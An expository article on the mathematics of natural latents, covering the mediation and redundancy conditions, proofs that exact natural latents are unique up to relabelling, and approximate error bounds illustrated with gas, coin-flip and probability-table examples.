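# The uniqueness of natural latents, exact and approximate

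## The two conditions and how their errors are measured

A natural latent is a variable that meets two conditions: it explains all the dependence between two or more observed variables, and it can be worked out from any one of them alone. In statistics, a latent variable is one that a model includes to explain the observed data but that nobody observes directly. John Wentworth and David Lorell set out the idea of natural latents in a 2023 LessWrong forum post, *Natural Latents: The Math*, and reworked it into a paper over the next two years. The most important result here is uniqueness, meaning that two variables that meet both conditions exactly differ only in their labels.

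*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) starts with two observers, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a probabilistic model of the same surroundings. Their models make the same predictions about certain data but may have entirely different internal structures. In an example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024), Alice treats a list of numbers as rolls of one biased die, while Bob predicts the same numbers with a large, complicated neural network. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous the problem that theories can agree on everything testable and still differ completely in their unobservable parts. The question is when Alice can be sure that her hidden variable is a function of Bob's, whatever hidden variable he uses. The answer bears on whether the terms of an old scientific theory survive into its successor, and on whether people can find their own concepts inside a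 neural network.

### Temperature as the intuitive case

In a gas at equilibrium in a closed container, the temperature approximately satisfies both conditions for two chunks of gas that are far apart. Let X1 be the full microscopic state of the left chunk (the position and motion of every molecule) and X2 that of the right chunk. To someone who does not know the temperature, the two chunks are correlated, because a hot left chunk means a hot right chunk. The first condition, mediation, holds because this correlation almost disappears once the temperature is known, since chaotic motion has scrambled everything else. The second condition, redundancy, holds because either chunk contains enough molecules to give a very precise estimate of the temperature.

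Other variables fail one condition or the other. A single bit for whether the gas is above 50°C can be read off either chunk, but it leaves out most of what the chunks share, so they stay correlated given the bit. The complete state of the left chunk, X1, mediates trivially, since given X1 there is nothing more to learn about X1, but nobody could reconstruct it from the right chunk. Temperature holds more information than the bit and less than the complete state. Wentworth and Lorell offer the gas as an intuition, without a calculation, and both conditions hold in it only approximately, so we need a way to measure the errors.

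### Observables, latents and bits

The observables X1, X2, ..., Xn are the variables whose joint distribution P everyone shares. A latent Λ is any variable we add to them by specifying P[Λ|X], the distribution of Λ for each possible value of the observables. If Λ is the average energy of a gas, P[Λ|X] puts all its weight on one value, because the microscopic state determines the average. If Λ is the unknown bias of a die, P[Λ|X] is the posterior distribution of the bias given the rolls.

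Three quantities from information theory measure the errors in bits. The entropy H(A) is the average of log2(1/P[a]), which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the value of A. The conditional entropy H(A|B) is the average number of bits still needed once B is known, and it is zero exactly when B determines A. The mutual information I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B) is the average reduction in the bits needed for A from knowing B. It is symmetric in A and B, and it is zero exactly when they are independent. Conditioning every term on a third variable C gives I(A;B|C) = H(A|C) − H(A|B,C).

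*A visual guide to natural latents* gives an example in which two variables share one bit. Let X1 and X2 each take values from 1 to 10, with both in 1–5 or both in 6–10, and all such pairs equally likely. Stating X2 without knowing X1 takes log2 10 ≈ 3.32 bits. Once X1 is known, only five values remain possible, so stating X2 takes log2 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. The mutual information is therefore exactly 1 bit, which tells us which half of the range both variables fall in.

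### Mediation

A latent Λ mediates, or is a mediator, if the observables are independent given Λ, so that P[X1,X2|Λ] = P[X1|Λ] P[X2|Λ]. In the example, the label of the half is a mediator because someone who knows that both values lie in 1–5 learns nothing more about X2 from X1.

To measure how far a latent falls short, Wentworth and Lorell compare the true distribution with the one that would hold if mediation were exact. Their yardstick is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P log2(P/Q). It gives the average number of extra bits one pays for encoding data from P with a code designed for Q, and it is zero only if P and Q coincide. Here the factor P[Λ] cancels, which leaves

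D( P[Λ,X1,X2] ‖ P[Λ] P[X1|Λ] P[X2|Λ] ) = Σ P[λ,x1,x2] log2( P[x1,x2|λ] / (P[x1|λ] P[x2|λ]) ) = I(X1;X2|Λ).

For two observables, the mediation error is their mutual information conditional on Λ. For n observables, the same divergence equals H(X1|Λ) + ... + H(Xn|Λ) − H(X1,...,Xn|Λ). In both cases, the error is zero only when the observables are mutually independent given Λ.

### Redundancy

The condition in the 2025 paper is deterministic redundancy, which means that each observable alone determines Λ, so there are functions f1 and f2 with Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2). A redund is a latent that satisfies a redundancy condition. The error for Xi is H(Λ|Xi), and "Xi determines Λ up to ε" means that H(Λ|Xi) is at most ε.

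This looks like a different kind of measurement from the divergence above, but it is the same one. If X determines Λ, then X mediates between Λ and a second copy of Λ, since the copy has nothing to add. So put Λ in place of both observables in the mediation formula, with X as the mediator. Given x, the probability that both copies equal λ is just P[λ|x], and the error becomes

Σ P[x,λ] log2( P[λ|x] / (P[λ|x] P[λ|x]) )
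= Σ P[x,λ] log2( 1/P[λ|x] ) = H(Λ|X).

If H(Λ|X) is at most ε, the best guess of Λ from X is right with probability at least 2^(−ε), which is about 99.3% for ε = 0.01, because entropy is never less than log2 of one over the largest probability. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, the 2024 post that introduced this form, left the question open, saying that low entropy "may or may not" imply that some function of X equals Λ with high probability. The converse is false, because entropy depends on how much a rare failure leaves unspecified as well as on how often it happens. Suppose Λ takes one fixed value 99% of the time and is otherwise a string of 1,000 random bits unrelated to the data. A constant guess is right 99% of the time, but H(Λ|X) is about 10 bits.

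The 2023 post used a weaker requirement, stochastic redundancy. Once either observable is known, the other adds nothing about Λ, though Λ may remain uncertain. The errors are I(Λ;X2|X1) and I(Λ;X1|X2). A comment under *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) gives an example in which the temperature of a bathroom influences whether the mirror fogs and whether someone gets goose pimples. After seeing the mirror, an observer learns almost nothing more about the temperature from the goose pimples, but still does not know the temperature. Another commenter pointed out that this works only if fog and goose pimples set in at about the same temperature. The example does not depend on the post's proof, which later turned out to have an invalid step.

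The two forms are related by a short identity:

I(Λ;X2|X1) = H(Λ|X1) − H(Λ|X1,X2).

The stochastic error is therefore never larger than the deterministic one, and the gap between them is H(Λ|X1,X2), the randomness that remains in Λ once all the data are known. If Λ is a function of the data, the gap is zero. Appending an unrelated coin flip to Λ raises each deterministic error by one bit but leaves the stochastic errors unchanged. Wentworth and Lorell moved away from the stochastic conditions because they allow this kind of added randomness. In the post announcing the 2025 paper, *Natural Latents: Latent Variables Stable Across Ontologies*, they call their earlier, stochastic write-up mediocre and blame an "ugly and confusing caveat" that ran through it.

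Here are the errors of five candidate latents in the ten-value example, in bits:

| Latent | Mediation | Deterministic, given X1 | Deterministic, given X2 | Stochastic, given X1 | Stochastic, given X2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which half of the range | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Which half, plus an unrelated coin flip | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A constant | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A copy of X1 | 0 | 0 | 2.32 | 0 | 2.32 |
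| The pair (X1, X2) | 0 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 |

The constant and the copy are available for any pair of observables. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen point out in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) that the constant has no redundancy error and a mediation error of I(X1;X2), while a copy of X1 mediates perfectly and its only error is H(X1|X2).

With more than two observables, one must choose between strong and weak redundancy. Weak redundancy requires only that one can recover Λ from all the observables but any one of them, so the deterministic error for leaving out Xj is the entropy of Λ given the rest. There is also a stochastic version, which Wentworth and Lorell used in the March 2025 version of the paper. *Calculating natural latents via resampling* (2024) illustrates the large difference between weak and strong redundancy with a biased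 die, where 999 rolls give about as much information about the bias as 1,000 do, but a single roll gives very little. With only two observables, leaving one out leaves a single observable, so the weak and strong conditions coincide. One can often use this by grouping the observables into two sets. If X1 is the first 500 rolls and X2 is the last 500, each gives a decent estimate of the bias.

The qualifier "to reasonable precision" matters in these examples because the low-order digits of a summary can make it fail both conditions. The 2023 post considers replacing the die's bias with the exact frequencies among the rolls. For a coin, the exact number of heads in 1,000 flips, together with 999 of the flips, determines the missing flip. If the coin is close to fair, the 999 flips alone therefore leave nearly a full bit of uncertainty about the count, and increasing the total number of flips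 does not help. Mediation also fails, because the flips are no longer independent once the total is fixed.

### The noisy bit

For a smaller example that is easier to calculate with, let X1 be a fair coin and let X2 be a copy of X1 that is flipped with probability p, where p lies between 0 and ½. X1 could be a bit sent down an unreliable line, and X2 the bit that arrives. Each of the two outcomes where they agree has probability (1−p)/2, and each of the two where they disagree has probability p/2. X2 is therefore also a fair coin, and the joint distribution is symmetric in X1 and X2.

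Write h(p) = p log2(1/p) + (1−p) log2(1/(1−p)) for the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Then

H(X1|X2) = H(X2|X1) = h(p) and I(X1;X2) = 1 − h(p).

The two bits are identical at p = 0 and independent at p = ½. At p = 0.01 they share about 0.92 bits of information, and about 0.08 bits of each remain unknown given the other. Alfred and Jeremy turned to the same family after their algebra software couldn't solve the general problem of finding the best latent, even for two binary variables.

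### What uniqueness assumes

The uniqueness result assumes that Alice and Bob have the same distribution P over the observables, though they may disagree about other things and may have learned from different sources. They must also divide the data into observables in the same way. Suppose U and V are independent fair coins and the data consist of four readings: U, U, V and V. If each observable contains one reading of U and one of V, the natural latent is the pair (U,V), which is two bits. If one observable contains both readings of U and the other contains both readings of V, the observables are independent and the natural latent is a constant, even though the distribution over the four readings is the same. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture the observables as separated in space or time, but the mathematics does not determine how to divide the data.

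Uniqueness does not guarantee that a natural latent exists. In the noisy bit with p strictly between 0 and ½, all four outcomes can occur, so the only function of X1 that always equals a function of X2 is a constant, and a constant does not mediate. The 2023 post says that no natural latent exists "to a good approximation" for two flips of a coin with unknown bias, because two flips are far too few to identify the bias. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the flips come out both heads a third of the time and both tails a third of the time, which makes them a noisy bit with p = ⅓. They share only about 0.08 bits. A constant latent therefore has a mediation error of only 0.08 bits and no redundancy error, even though it explains none of the dependence. An error in bits means little unless it is compared with I(X1;X2), the total amount of dependence to explain.

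## Why an exact natural latent is unique

When an exact natural latent exists, it is unique up to relabelling. The proof applies twice a theorem that Wentworth and Lorell call "Mediator Determines Redund". By this theorem, if Λ is any mediator and Λ' is any redund, then Λ determines Λ'.

In the gas, Alice's redund might be the bit for whether the temperature is above 50°C. Bob could use a huge range of mediators, such as the full history of all the molecules between the two chunks, which Wentworth and Lorell mention in the 2023 post. If both conditions held exactly, anyone could work out Alice's bit from Bob's mediator, whichever one he chose.

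### The proof

Because Λ' is a redund, there are functions f1 and f2 with Λ' = f1(X1) = f2(X2) with probability 1. Take all the variables to be discrete, and fix a value λ that Λ takes with positive probability. Given Λ = λ, X1 and X2 are independent. Since f1(X1) depends only on X1 and f2(X2) only on X2, these two are also independent given λ. Yet they are always equal. So for any value v,

P[Λ'=v|λ] = P[f1(X1)=v and f2(X2)=v|λ]
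= P[f1(X1)=v|λ] P[f2(X2)=v|λ]
= P[Λ'=v|λ]².

Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares, so each value of Λ' has probability 0 or 1 given λ. These probabilities sum to 1, so exactly one value, which we call g(λ), has probability 1. This holds for every λ, so Λ' = g(Λ), which proves the theorem.

The same proof fits on one line in bits:

H(Λ'|Λ) = I(f1(X1);f2(X2)|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) = 0.

The first step holds because a variable's mutual information with itself equals its entropy. The inequality holds because applying a function to X1 or X2 cannot increase their mutual information.

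*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* compares Λ to a pipe between X1 and X2. If the pipe is the only connection, anything present at both ends must have passed through it. This picture can mislead if a redund may contain randomness from outside the data. Suppose Λ contains an unrelated coin flip, and Λ' records whether the flip matches some bit of X. Then Λ' depends on Λ and X jointly, which the pipe picture leaves out. In 2023, Wentworth and Lorell needed an extra assumption to exclude such cases. Deterministic redundancy makes that assumption unnecessary, because a function of X1 cannot contain outside randomness.

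Deterministic redundancy also resolves a concern that *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* raises about proofs of this kind. Alice's model contains her latent and Bob's contains his, so it may seem that neither has a joint distribution over both. We can construct a joint distribution over everything in the proof from P, Bob's P[Λ|X], and Alice's latent, which is f1(X1). For readers who still object, the post suggests replacing entropy with Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces a given string), which applies to individual values and needs no distribution over the latents.

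With more than two observables, the theorem still holds if only two of them each determine Λ', provided that those two are independent given Λ. One observable would not be enough, because a constant Λ trivially mediates when there is nothing to mediate between, but it does not determine X1, which is a possible Λ'.

Weak redundancy is also sufficient when all n observables are mutually independent given Λ. In that case, any values that are individually possible given λ can occur together, so any possible combination can be reached from any other by changing one observable at a time. Changing Xj alone cannot change Λ', because the remaining observables already determine it. Λ' therefore has the same value for every combination possible given λ.

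### The smallest mediator and the largest redund

Now suppose that Λ and Λ' are both natural latents. Λ is a mediator and Λ' is a redund, so Λ determines Λ'. But Λ' is also a mediator and Λ is also a redund, so Λ' determines Λ. Each value of one latent therefore goes with exactly one value of the other, and the paired values have the same probability. The two latents are isomorphic. (This fails for stochastic natural latents, since each could include a coin flip that the other lacks.)

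Applied to a natural latent and another variable, the theorem also implies that every mediator determines the natural latent and that the natural latent determines every redund. The natural latent is therefore the smallest mediator and the largest redund. "Smallest" and "largest" refer here to which variable determines which, but entropy follows the same order, so no mediator has less entropy than the natural latent and no redund has more.

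We can also say exactly how much entropy that is. Since X2 determines Λ, adding Λ to X2 adds nothing, and so

I(X1;X2) = I(X1;X2,Λ) = I(X1;Λ) + I(X1;X2|Λ) = H(Λ) + 0.

An exact natural latent contains exactly as many bits as the observables share. In the ten-value example, the observables share one bit, and the label of the half contains one bit.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that these properties could lead very different systems to arrive at the same variable. A system that predicts some observables from others through a narrow channel can use the smallest mediator. A system that must keep working when individual inputs fail can use the largest redund. They offer this as an intuition. The theorem is about which variables satisfy the conditions, and showing that any particular system learns them would take a separate argument.

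The 2025 paper also proves a converse. Suppose Alice wants her latent to be a function of Bob's, no matter which mediator he uses. Bob might use X1, which is trivially a mediator, so X1 must determine Alice's latent. He might use X2 instead, so X2 must determine it too. Together, these two requirements are deterministic redundancy. A mediator that meets them is a natural latent, so natural latents are the only mediators guaranteed to be a function of any mediator Bob uses.

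One reader of the paper remarked that the converse needs the assumption that Alice's latent is a mediator. Without that assumption, the argument shows that a latent is a function of every mediator if and only if it is a redund. A constant is a redund, so Alice's latent could be a constant, which is a function of anything Bob might choose and explains nothing. The guarantee limits how much Alice's latent can contain, and mediation ensures that it contains enough.

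The word "every" also matters. If Alice's latent is a copy of X1 and Bob's is the pair (X1, X2), hers is a function of his only because his contains all the data, and hers is generally not natural.

The matching converse fails for redunds, because the largest redund need not be natural. Every pair of variables has a largest redund. *Distributions Attaining Secret Key at a Rate of the Conditional Mutual Information* (2015) describes it as the maximal common variable of the pair, unique up to relabelling. Information theorists call its entropy the Gács–Körner common information. In the noisy bit, the only redund is a constant, which is therefore the largest, but it does not mediate. The noisy bit also has no smallest mediator, which would have to be a function of X1 alone and also of X2 alone.

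### The table of blocks

We can see from a table of P whether an exact natural latent exists. The table has a row for each value of X1 and a column for each value of X2, and each cell contains the probability of that pair. *A short proof of the Gács–Körner theorem* (2023) defines the blocks of this table by linking any two cells of positive probability that lie in the same row or column. A block consists of all the cells that can be reached from one another through these links. Two blocks never share a row or column, because their cells in it would be linked, making them a single block.

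A redund is constant within a block, because moving along a row leaves X1 and hence f1(X1) unchanged, and moving along a column leaves f2(X2) unchanged. The block label is a redund, because the row alone determines the block, and so does the column. Any other redund either relabels the blocks or merges some of them, so the block label is the largest redund. If a natural latent exists, it must be the block label, which mediates exactly when X1 and X2 are independent within each block.

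Wentworth and Lorell state this as the requirement that the observables be independent given the value of a deterministic constraint between them, f1(X1) = f2(X2). The definition is older than the name "natural latent". *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) says that a "common core" Q of two variables X and Y "perfectly resolves" them if I(X;Y|Q) = 0 (exact mediation) and H(Q|X) = H(Q|Y) = 0 (exact deterministic redundancy).

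Here is a table with two blocks:

| | X2 = 1 | X2 = 2 | X2 = 3 | X2 = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 = 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| X1 = 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| X1 = 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| X1 = 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Links from the top left cell lead only to the other three cells in that corner. These four cells form block A, with total probability 0.6, and the four cells at the bottom right form block B, with total probability 0.4. Inside A, X2 is equally likely to be 1 or 2 in either row. Inside B, X2 is 3 with probability 1/4 and 4 with probability 3/4 in either row. The observables are therefore independent inside each block, and the block label is an exact natural latent. Its entropy is h(0.4) ≈ 0.97 bits, which matches the mutual information calculated directly, H(X1) − H(X1|X2) ≈ 1.92 − 0.95 = 0.97 bits.

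Suppose Bob looks for a mediator that does not reveal the block. Some value λ of that mediator would have to be compatible with both a cell in A, say (1,1), and a cell in B, say (3,3). Then X1 = 1 and X2 = 3 would each be possible given λ. Because X1 and X2 are independent given λ, the pair (1,3) would also be possible, but that cell has probability zero. So each value of any mediator must be compatible with only one block. Bob's mediator may still contain more detail than the block. For example, a latent with the three values "A with X1 = 1", "A with X1 = 2" and "B" is a mediator, and Alice can read the block off it, but X2 alone does not determine its value.

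Small changes to the table can remove the natural latent. If the two rows of the bottom right corner become 0.15, 0.05 and 0.05, 0.15, the blocks stay the same, but X1 and X2 are no longer independent inside B. The label then has a mediation error of about 0.08 bits, and no exact natural latent exists. Independence also requires every cell inside a block to have positive probability, so a single zero in the corner of a block rules out an exact natural latent.

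The other kind of change is more drastic. If we move a probability of 0.001 from cell (1,1) of the original table to cell (1,3), row 1 links the two blocks and the whole table becomes one block. The only redund left is a constant, although X1 and X2 still share about 0.96 bits. The old label read off the row matches the same label read off the column 99.9% of the time, but the exact theorem requires them to match with probability 1. *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* makes the general point that the exact common information can be zero even when removing a few improbable links would split the table into many sizeable blocks. Applying natural latents to noisy data therefore requires the approximate version.

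The zeros in the table are therefore essential. A table with no zeros is a single block, so its only possible natural latent is a constant, which is a mediator only if X1 and X2 are independent. A reader of the 2023 post asked why zeros are needed, since mixing a little noise into every variable can leave no probability at zero. The reply in the discussion under Wentworth and Lorell's post uses the gas as an example. If one chunk gives an estimate of 10°C, the probability that another gives 20°C must be close to zero for the two chunks to carry the same temperature, and exactly zero for the natural latent to be exact.

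The same discussion includes a method, based on this argument, for finding the exact latent. Under redundancy, P[Λ|x1] must equal P[Λ|x2] wherever the pair (x1,x2) has positive probability. We can find the blocks by following these equalities from cell to cell.

The same blocks appear in statistics, in the study of a rule about conditional independence called the intersection property. Under this rule, if a variable X is independent of B given A, and independent of A given B, then X is independent of A and B together. The rule fails when there is more than one block and X is the block label, because A and B each determine the label completely. *On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence* (2014) shows that the rule holds for every X exactly when there is only one block. Researchers often assume that all probabilities are positive so that the rule applies, but *On the Intersection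 and Composition properties of conditional independence* (2025) points out that some cells can be zero, provided that the positive ones still link up into a single block.

### What relabelling leaves open

An isomorphism need not preserve the names of the values, their order or the distances between them, because both conditions involve only probabilities. Alice may call the blocks A and B while Bob calls them 1 and 0. If temperature in whole degrees were an exact natural latent, a code that swapped 10° with 90° and shuffled everything in between would be an equally good natural latent. Alice could not assume that two values close together in Bob's latent stand for similar states of the gas.

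In the exact case, Alice and Bob can at least write a dictionary between their latents. X1 determines both latents, so each time they look at the same X1, they learn which of Alice's values goes with which of Bob's. The dictionary is complete once every value has come up. This requires them to know that they are looking at the same X1. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that people who use natural latents to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which latents, and over which parts of the world.

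The theorem also doesn't determine which observables to use, and a different choice can change the latent, as it did for the readings of U and V. In the discussion under Wentworth and Lorell's post, a reader imagines three boxes of doughnuts at an office. All three have the same ratio of big to small doughnuts, but only boxes 1 and 2 have the same ratio of vanilla to chocolate. To apply the theorem, suppose that nobody knows the ratios beforehand, box 3's flavour ratio is unrelated to the others, each box contains enough doughnuts to reveal its own ratios, and nothing else connects the boxes. The natural latent between boxes 1 and 2 is then the pair of ratios, size and flavour. Between boxes 1 and 3, it is the size ratio alone. There is no natural latent over all three boxes, because the size ratio is the only information they all share, and knowing it leaves the flavours in boxes 1 and 2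 correlated.

Another reader suggested splitting each doughnut into two variables, its size and its flavour. The sizes then have a natural latent across all three boxes. The same reader conceded that one can find matching parts in almost any set of variables, even unrelated ones, and proposed checking how much of the original information those parts account for. A different commenter in the thread expects physics to settle most of the choice of how to divide the variables, because sensors and actuators occupy particular places, so anything that observes the world already receives its data in local pieces. This may well work for chunks of gas, but it is less obvious how it would help separate size from flavour, since both are properties of the same doughnut.

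## How the bound grows with the errors

Moving a probability of 0.001 between two cells of the table of blocks was enough to remove its exact natural latent. The approximate version of "Mediator Determines Redund" covers cases like this. For two observables, it states that

H(Λ'|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(Λ'|X1) + H(Λ'|X2).

The right side is the mediation error of Λ plus the two redundancy errors of Λ'. If all three errors are zero, Λ determines Λ', which is the exact theorem. The bound does not depend on the redundancy errors of Λ or the mediation error of Λ', so Λ can be any approximate mediator and Λ' any approximate redund.

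Roughly, each error on the right allows for one kind of information that Λ' could contain and Λ could lack. Λ' may contain up to H(Λ'|X1) bits that are not in X1, and up to H(Λ'|X2) bits that are in X1 but not in X2. The rest of Λ' is common to both observables, and Λ can lack at most I(X1;X2|Λ) bits of what they have in common.

### The proof by the chain rule

The proof has two steps. First, split the uncertainty about Λ' given Λ into the part that X1 removes and the part that remains:

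H(Λ'|Λ) = I(Λ';X1|Λ) + H(Λ'|X1,Λ)
≤ I(Λ';X1|Λ) + H(Λ'|X1).

The inequality holds because knowing one more variable, here Λ, cannot increase the average uncertainty.

Next, find a limit for the part that X1 removes. X1 carries at least as much information about the pair (X2,Λ') as about Λ' alone, and the chain rule splits the information about the pair into two terms:

I(Λ';X1|Λ) ≤ I(X2,Λ';X1|Λ)
= I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ';X1|X2,Λ)
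≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(Λ'|X2).

The last line uses the fact that, once we have seen X2, learning X1 cannot remove more uncertainty about Λ' than remains. Combining the two steps gives the theorem. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* has a similar proof, with any two disjoint groups of observables in place of X1 and X2.

This proof uses only the facts that conditional entropy and conditional mutual information are never negative. Information theorists call an inequality proved this way Shannon-type, which *Secret Sharing on Superconcentrator* (2023) defines as one that follows from adding non-negative multiples of those two basic inequalities. The theorem therefore holds for every joint distribution of the four variables, however Alice's latent and Bob's are related given the data.

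Keeping track of everything the proof throws away shows exactly how loose the bound is. The right side exceeds the left by

I(Λ;Λ'|X1) + I(Λ;Λ'|X2) + I(X1;X2|Λ,Λ') + H(Λ'|Λ,X1,X2).

The bound is loose if Λ helps predict Λ' even after we see one of the observables, if the observables stay dependent given both latents, or if Λ' contains randomness that nothing else accounts for.

### Two approximate natural latents

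Suppose Λ and Λ' are both approximate natural latents, with every error at most ε. The theorem gives H(Λ'|Λ) ≤ 3ε. Swapping their roles gives H(Λ|Λ') ≤ 3ε, so the two are approximately isomorphic. Some pairs reach 3ε exactly, so no smaller multiple of ε is a valid bound in general. With ε = 0.01, each latent leaves at most 0.03 bits of uncertainty about the other, and someone who knows one can guess the other correctly at least 97.9% of the time.

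Whether 3ε is small depends on how much the observables share. To see this, let Λ be a constant, whose mediation error is I(X1;X2). The theorem then becomes

H(Λ') ≤ I(X1;X2) + H(Λ'|X1) + H(Λ'|X2),

which limits the size of any approximate redund. In the other direction, a mediator with error ε must contain at least I(X1;X2) − ε bits, because it has to account for all but ε of the dependence. An approximate natural latent therefore has an entropy between I(X1;X2) − ε and I(X1;X2) + 2ε. If 3ε is as large as I(X1;X2), the theorem has very little to offer. Two flips of a coin with unknown bias are an example, since a constant latent has an error equal to everything the flips share, and 3ε is then three times that.

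The altered table of blocks is a much better case. Let one candidate be the block label read off the row and the other the label read off the column. Their errors, in bits, are:

| Latent | Mediation | Redundancy, given X1 | Redundancy, given X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label read off the row | 0.0016 | 0 | 0.0081 |
| Label read off the column | 0.0020 | 0.0091 | 0 |

The row label therefore determines the column label up to 0.0016 + 0.0091 + 0 = 0.0107 bits, and the column label determines the row label up to 0.0020 + 0 + 0.0081 = 0.0101 bits. Calculating the two conditional entropies directly gives the same values to within 0.00001 bits, so the bound is almost exact here. X1 and X2 share about 0.96 bits of information, and the two labels have nearly all of it in common.

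As Wentworth and Lorell point out, the rule that only natural latents guarantee translation also has an approximate version. Suppose Alice wants her latent to be determined up to δ bits by whichever mediator Bob uses. X1 and X2 are themselves mediators, so both of her redundancy errors must be at most δ. Together with the theorem, this implies that the largest possible value of H(Λ'|Λ) over all exact mediators Λ lies between the larger of her two redundancy errors and their sum. If Bob's mediator is only approximate, the upper bound grows by at most its mediation error.

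### The proof by diagrams

Wentworth and Lorell reach the same bound with Bayes nets, diagrams whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which others. A diagram's error is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the one the diagram describes. The diagram X1 ← Λ → X2 means that Λ mediates between X1 and X2. The diagram Λ' ← X1 → Λ', in which Λ' appears twice, means that X1 determines Λ', and its error is H(Λ'|X1).

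The main tool is the Dangly Bit Lemma. If X determines Y up to ε bits, and a diagram that includes X has an error of ε', then we can add a copy of Y as a child of X, and the new diagram's error is at most ε + ε'. Adding the copy actually increases the error by I(Y;Z|X), where Z is all the other variables in the diagram, and this is at most H(Y|X).

Start with X1 ← Λ → X2 and hang one copy of Λ' from X1 and another from X2. The result is

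Λ' ← X1 ← Λ → X2 → Λ',

with an error of at most the mediation error plus the two redundancy errors. In this chain, anything that connects the two copies of Λ' has to pass through Λ. We can therefore drop X1 and X2 and keep Λ' ← Λ → Λ', whose error is H(Λ'|Λ). This last step costs nothing, because it only passes from a diagram to one of its consequences.

Other steps add more to the error bound. *Some rules for an algebra of Bayes nets*, which sets out the wider system of rules, includes a "Frankenstein Rule" for combining diagrams over the same variables. If a single ordering of the variables fits all the diagrams, we can build a new one by choosing, for each variable, which diagram to take its incoming arrows from. In the simple version of the rule, the new diagram's error bound is the sum of the full errors of all the original diagrams, even though the new diagram uses only some arrows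 from each. A finer version splits each diagram's error into one term per variable and adds only the terms for the variables whose incoming arrows come from that diagram.

A "Stitching Rule" joins two diagrams that share some variables. Its error bound is the sum of the two diagrams' errors and the error in assuming that the shared variables account for all dependence between the other variables.

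The original list of free steps allowed reordering the variables in any fully connected part of a diagram. A reader helped show that this is wrong if arrows enter that part from outside. Under the general rule that later replaced the list, a step is free if every distribution that fits the old diagram exactly also fits the new one exactly.

Diagrams make it easy to carry errors through a long proof, but the resulting bound depends on which steps the proof takes and how carefully one adds up the errors. Wentworth and Lorell's numerical example shows this on a small scale.

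### A thousand flips, twice

Carol has a coin of unknown bias, and every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median of the flips, which is the side that came up more often. The script for the example counts a tie as heads. She then flips the coin another 1,000 times. Let X1 and X2 be the two batches, Λ the bias, and Λ' the median of the first batch.

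The flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. The first batch determines its own median, so H(Λ'|X1) is also zero. The only nonzero error is H(Λ'|X2), the uncertainty about the first batch's median given only the second batch.

To calculate it, let N1 and N2 be the numbers of heads. Because all biases are equally likely, N2 is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1,000. For each value of N2, we can find the probability of every value of N1, add up the probabilities of the values below 500, and take the binary entropy of the total. Averaged over N2, this comes to about 0.058 bits. Wentworth and Lorell check this with a rough estimate. The second batch locates the bias to within about 0.03, so the first median is quite uncertain only if the bias is within 0.03 of ½. That happens 6% of the time, and the median then has about one bit of entropy, so the average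 is about 0.06 bits.

Wentworth and Lorell use a single figure, ε, for both redundancy errors. Their bound is the mediation error plus 2ε, so the bias determines the median up to about 0.12 bits. They leave it as an exercise to improve this to 0.058 by tracking the two redundancy errors separately. The chain-rule proof keeps them separate from the start, so it gives 0 + 0 + 0.058 directly. The March 2025 version of the paper used a looser formula that also doubled the mediation error, but the result was still 0.12 because that error is zero here.

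Even 0.058 bits is more than the true value of H(Λ'|Λ), which is about 0.041 bits when calculated directly, smaller by a factor of √2. Predicting the first median from the second batch instead of from the bias adds the chance variation in the second batch to that in the first. This doubles the variance, which makes the spread √2 times as wide, and the entropy is proportional to the spread. The difference of 0.017 bits is the term I(Λ;Λ'|X2) in the formula for the looseness of the bound.

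The redundancy error shrinks slowly as the batches grow. For batches of n flips, it is about 1.84/√n bits, so getting it down to 0.01 bits would take batches of about 34,000 flips. Any rounded estimate behaves in much the same way, because two estimates of the same quantity can fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. Suppose Alice estimates the temperature from one chunk of gas and rounds it to the nearest degree. If the difference between her unrounded estimate and one from another chunk has a standard deviation of s degrees, with s well below 1, the other chunk leaves about 2.6s bits of her rounded value unknown.

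Carol's example illustrates only one direction of the theorem, because the median is not an approximate natural latent. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, mostly because both depend on the exact bias, and the median leaves about 2.9 of those bits unexplained. The bias nearly determines the median, but knowing the median isn't enough to work out the bias.

### More than two observables

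What happens with n observables depends on which form of redundancy holds. If each observable alone nearly determines Λ', we can pick any two of them, Xi and Xj, and apply the theorem to that pair:

H(Λ'|Λ) ≤ I(Xi;Xj|Λ) + H(Λ'|Xi) + H(Λ'|Xj).

The mediation error for a pair is never larger than the error for all n observables, because leaving out variables cannot add dependence. The limit of 3ε therefore still holds, with no factor of n.

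Extra observables can even improve the bound, because we are free to use the best pair. Suppose n is even, and divide the observables into n/2 separate pairs. The mediation errors of these pairs add up to at most the mediation error of the whole set, so the average pair has at most 2/n of it. Since the theorem holds for every pair, it also holds for the average over the pairs:

H(Λ'|Λ) ≤ (2/n) × (mediation error of Λ + sum of the n redundancy errors of Λ').

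With ten observables and every error equal to 0.01 bits, this gives 0.022 bits instead of 0.03.

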